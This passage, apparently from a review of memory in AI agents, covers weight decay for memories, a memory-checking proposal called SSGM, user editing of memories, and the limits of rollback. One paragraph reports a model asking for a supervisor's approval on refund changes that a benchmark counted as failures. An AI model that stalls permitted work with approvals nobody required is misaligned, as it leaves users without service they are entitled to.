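$$w=\exp\left[-\left(\frac{\Delta\tau}{\eta}\right)^\kappa\right]$$

where $\Delta\tau$ is the time since the agent last used the memory successfully, $\eta$ sets how quickly the weight falls, and $\kappa$ sets the shape of the decline. With $\eta=30$ days and $\kappa=1$, a memory that the agent used yesterday has a weight of 0.97, and one it has not used for 90 days has a weight of 0.05. An old address could stay fresh because the agent keeps using it, while a rarely needed note about an allergy fades. The date on which someone last confirmed a fact would be a better guide.

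Lam and colleagues have not tested SSGM as a whole and present its expected benefits as hypotheses. Other experiments partly support some of its components. Zhang and colleagues got better results from lessons written in a single pass, which supports periodic rebuilding. The *ChronoMem* results support keeping earlier states. CUPMEM supports checking memories when they are stored, but its check can retire an old memory in favour of new evidence, while SSGM's rejects the new evidence. Lam and colleagues acknowledge that a strict check could block a genuine change, such as a new address.

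A person can often settle such a conflict easily. Memory Sandbox, an interface described by Ding and colleagues, lets users see, edit and delete an assistant's memories. Editing a memory does not update summaries made from the old version, so the software still has to trace those. Asking for confirmation also slows work down. In a separate test by Mishra and Mishra, Claude Opus 4.8 completed only 75 per cent of the changed-refund tasks when given full transcripts. It recalled the amounts but sometimes asked for a supervisor's approval because the only evidence for the change was the customer's word. The benchmark counted this as failure, though a business might prefer it for large payments.

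### Effects outside the memory

Restoring an agent's memory to an earlier state does not reverse the actions it has taken since. Of the 435 works that Ding and colleagues surveyed, only 27 include any form of rollback, and fewer still deal with outside effects such as payments. An agent restored to a point before it paid a refund has no record of the payment and may pay it again. The software therefore needs to keep a separate log of outside actions that rollback does not erase, and to check it before each new action.

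An agent can also get stuck when its environment is restored but a misleading lesson stays in its memory. In a household task in *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026), the software correctly returned the simulated room to its state before the agent picked up the wrong towel. But the agent kept a lesson from its failed attempt that discouraged it from choosing the right cloth, and it immediately made the same mistake again.
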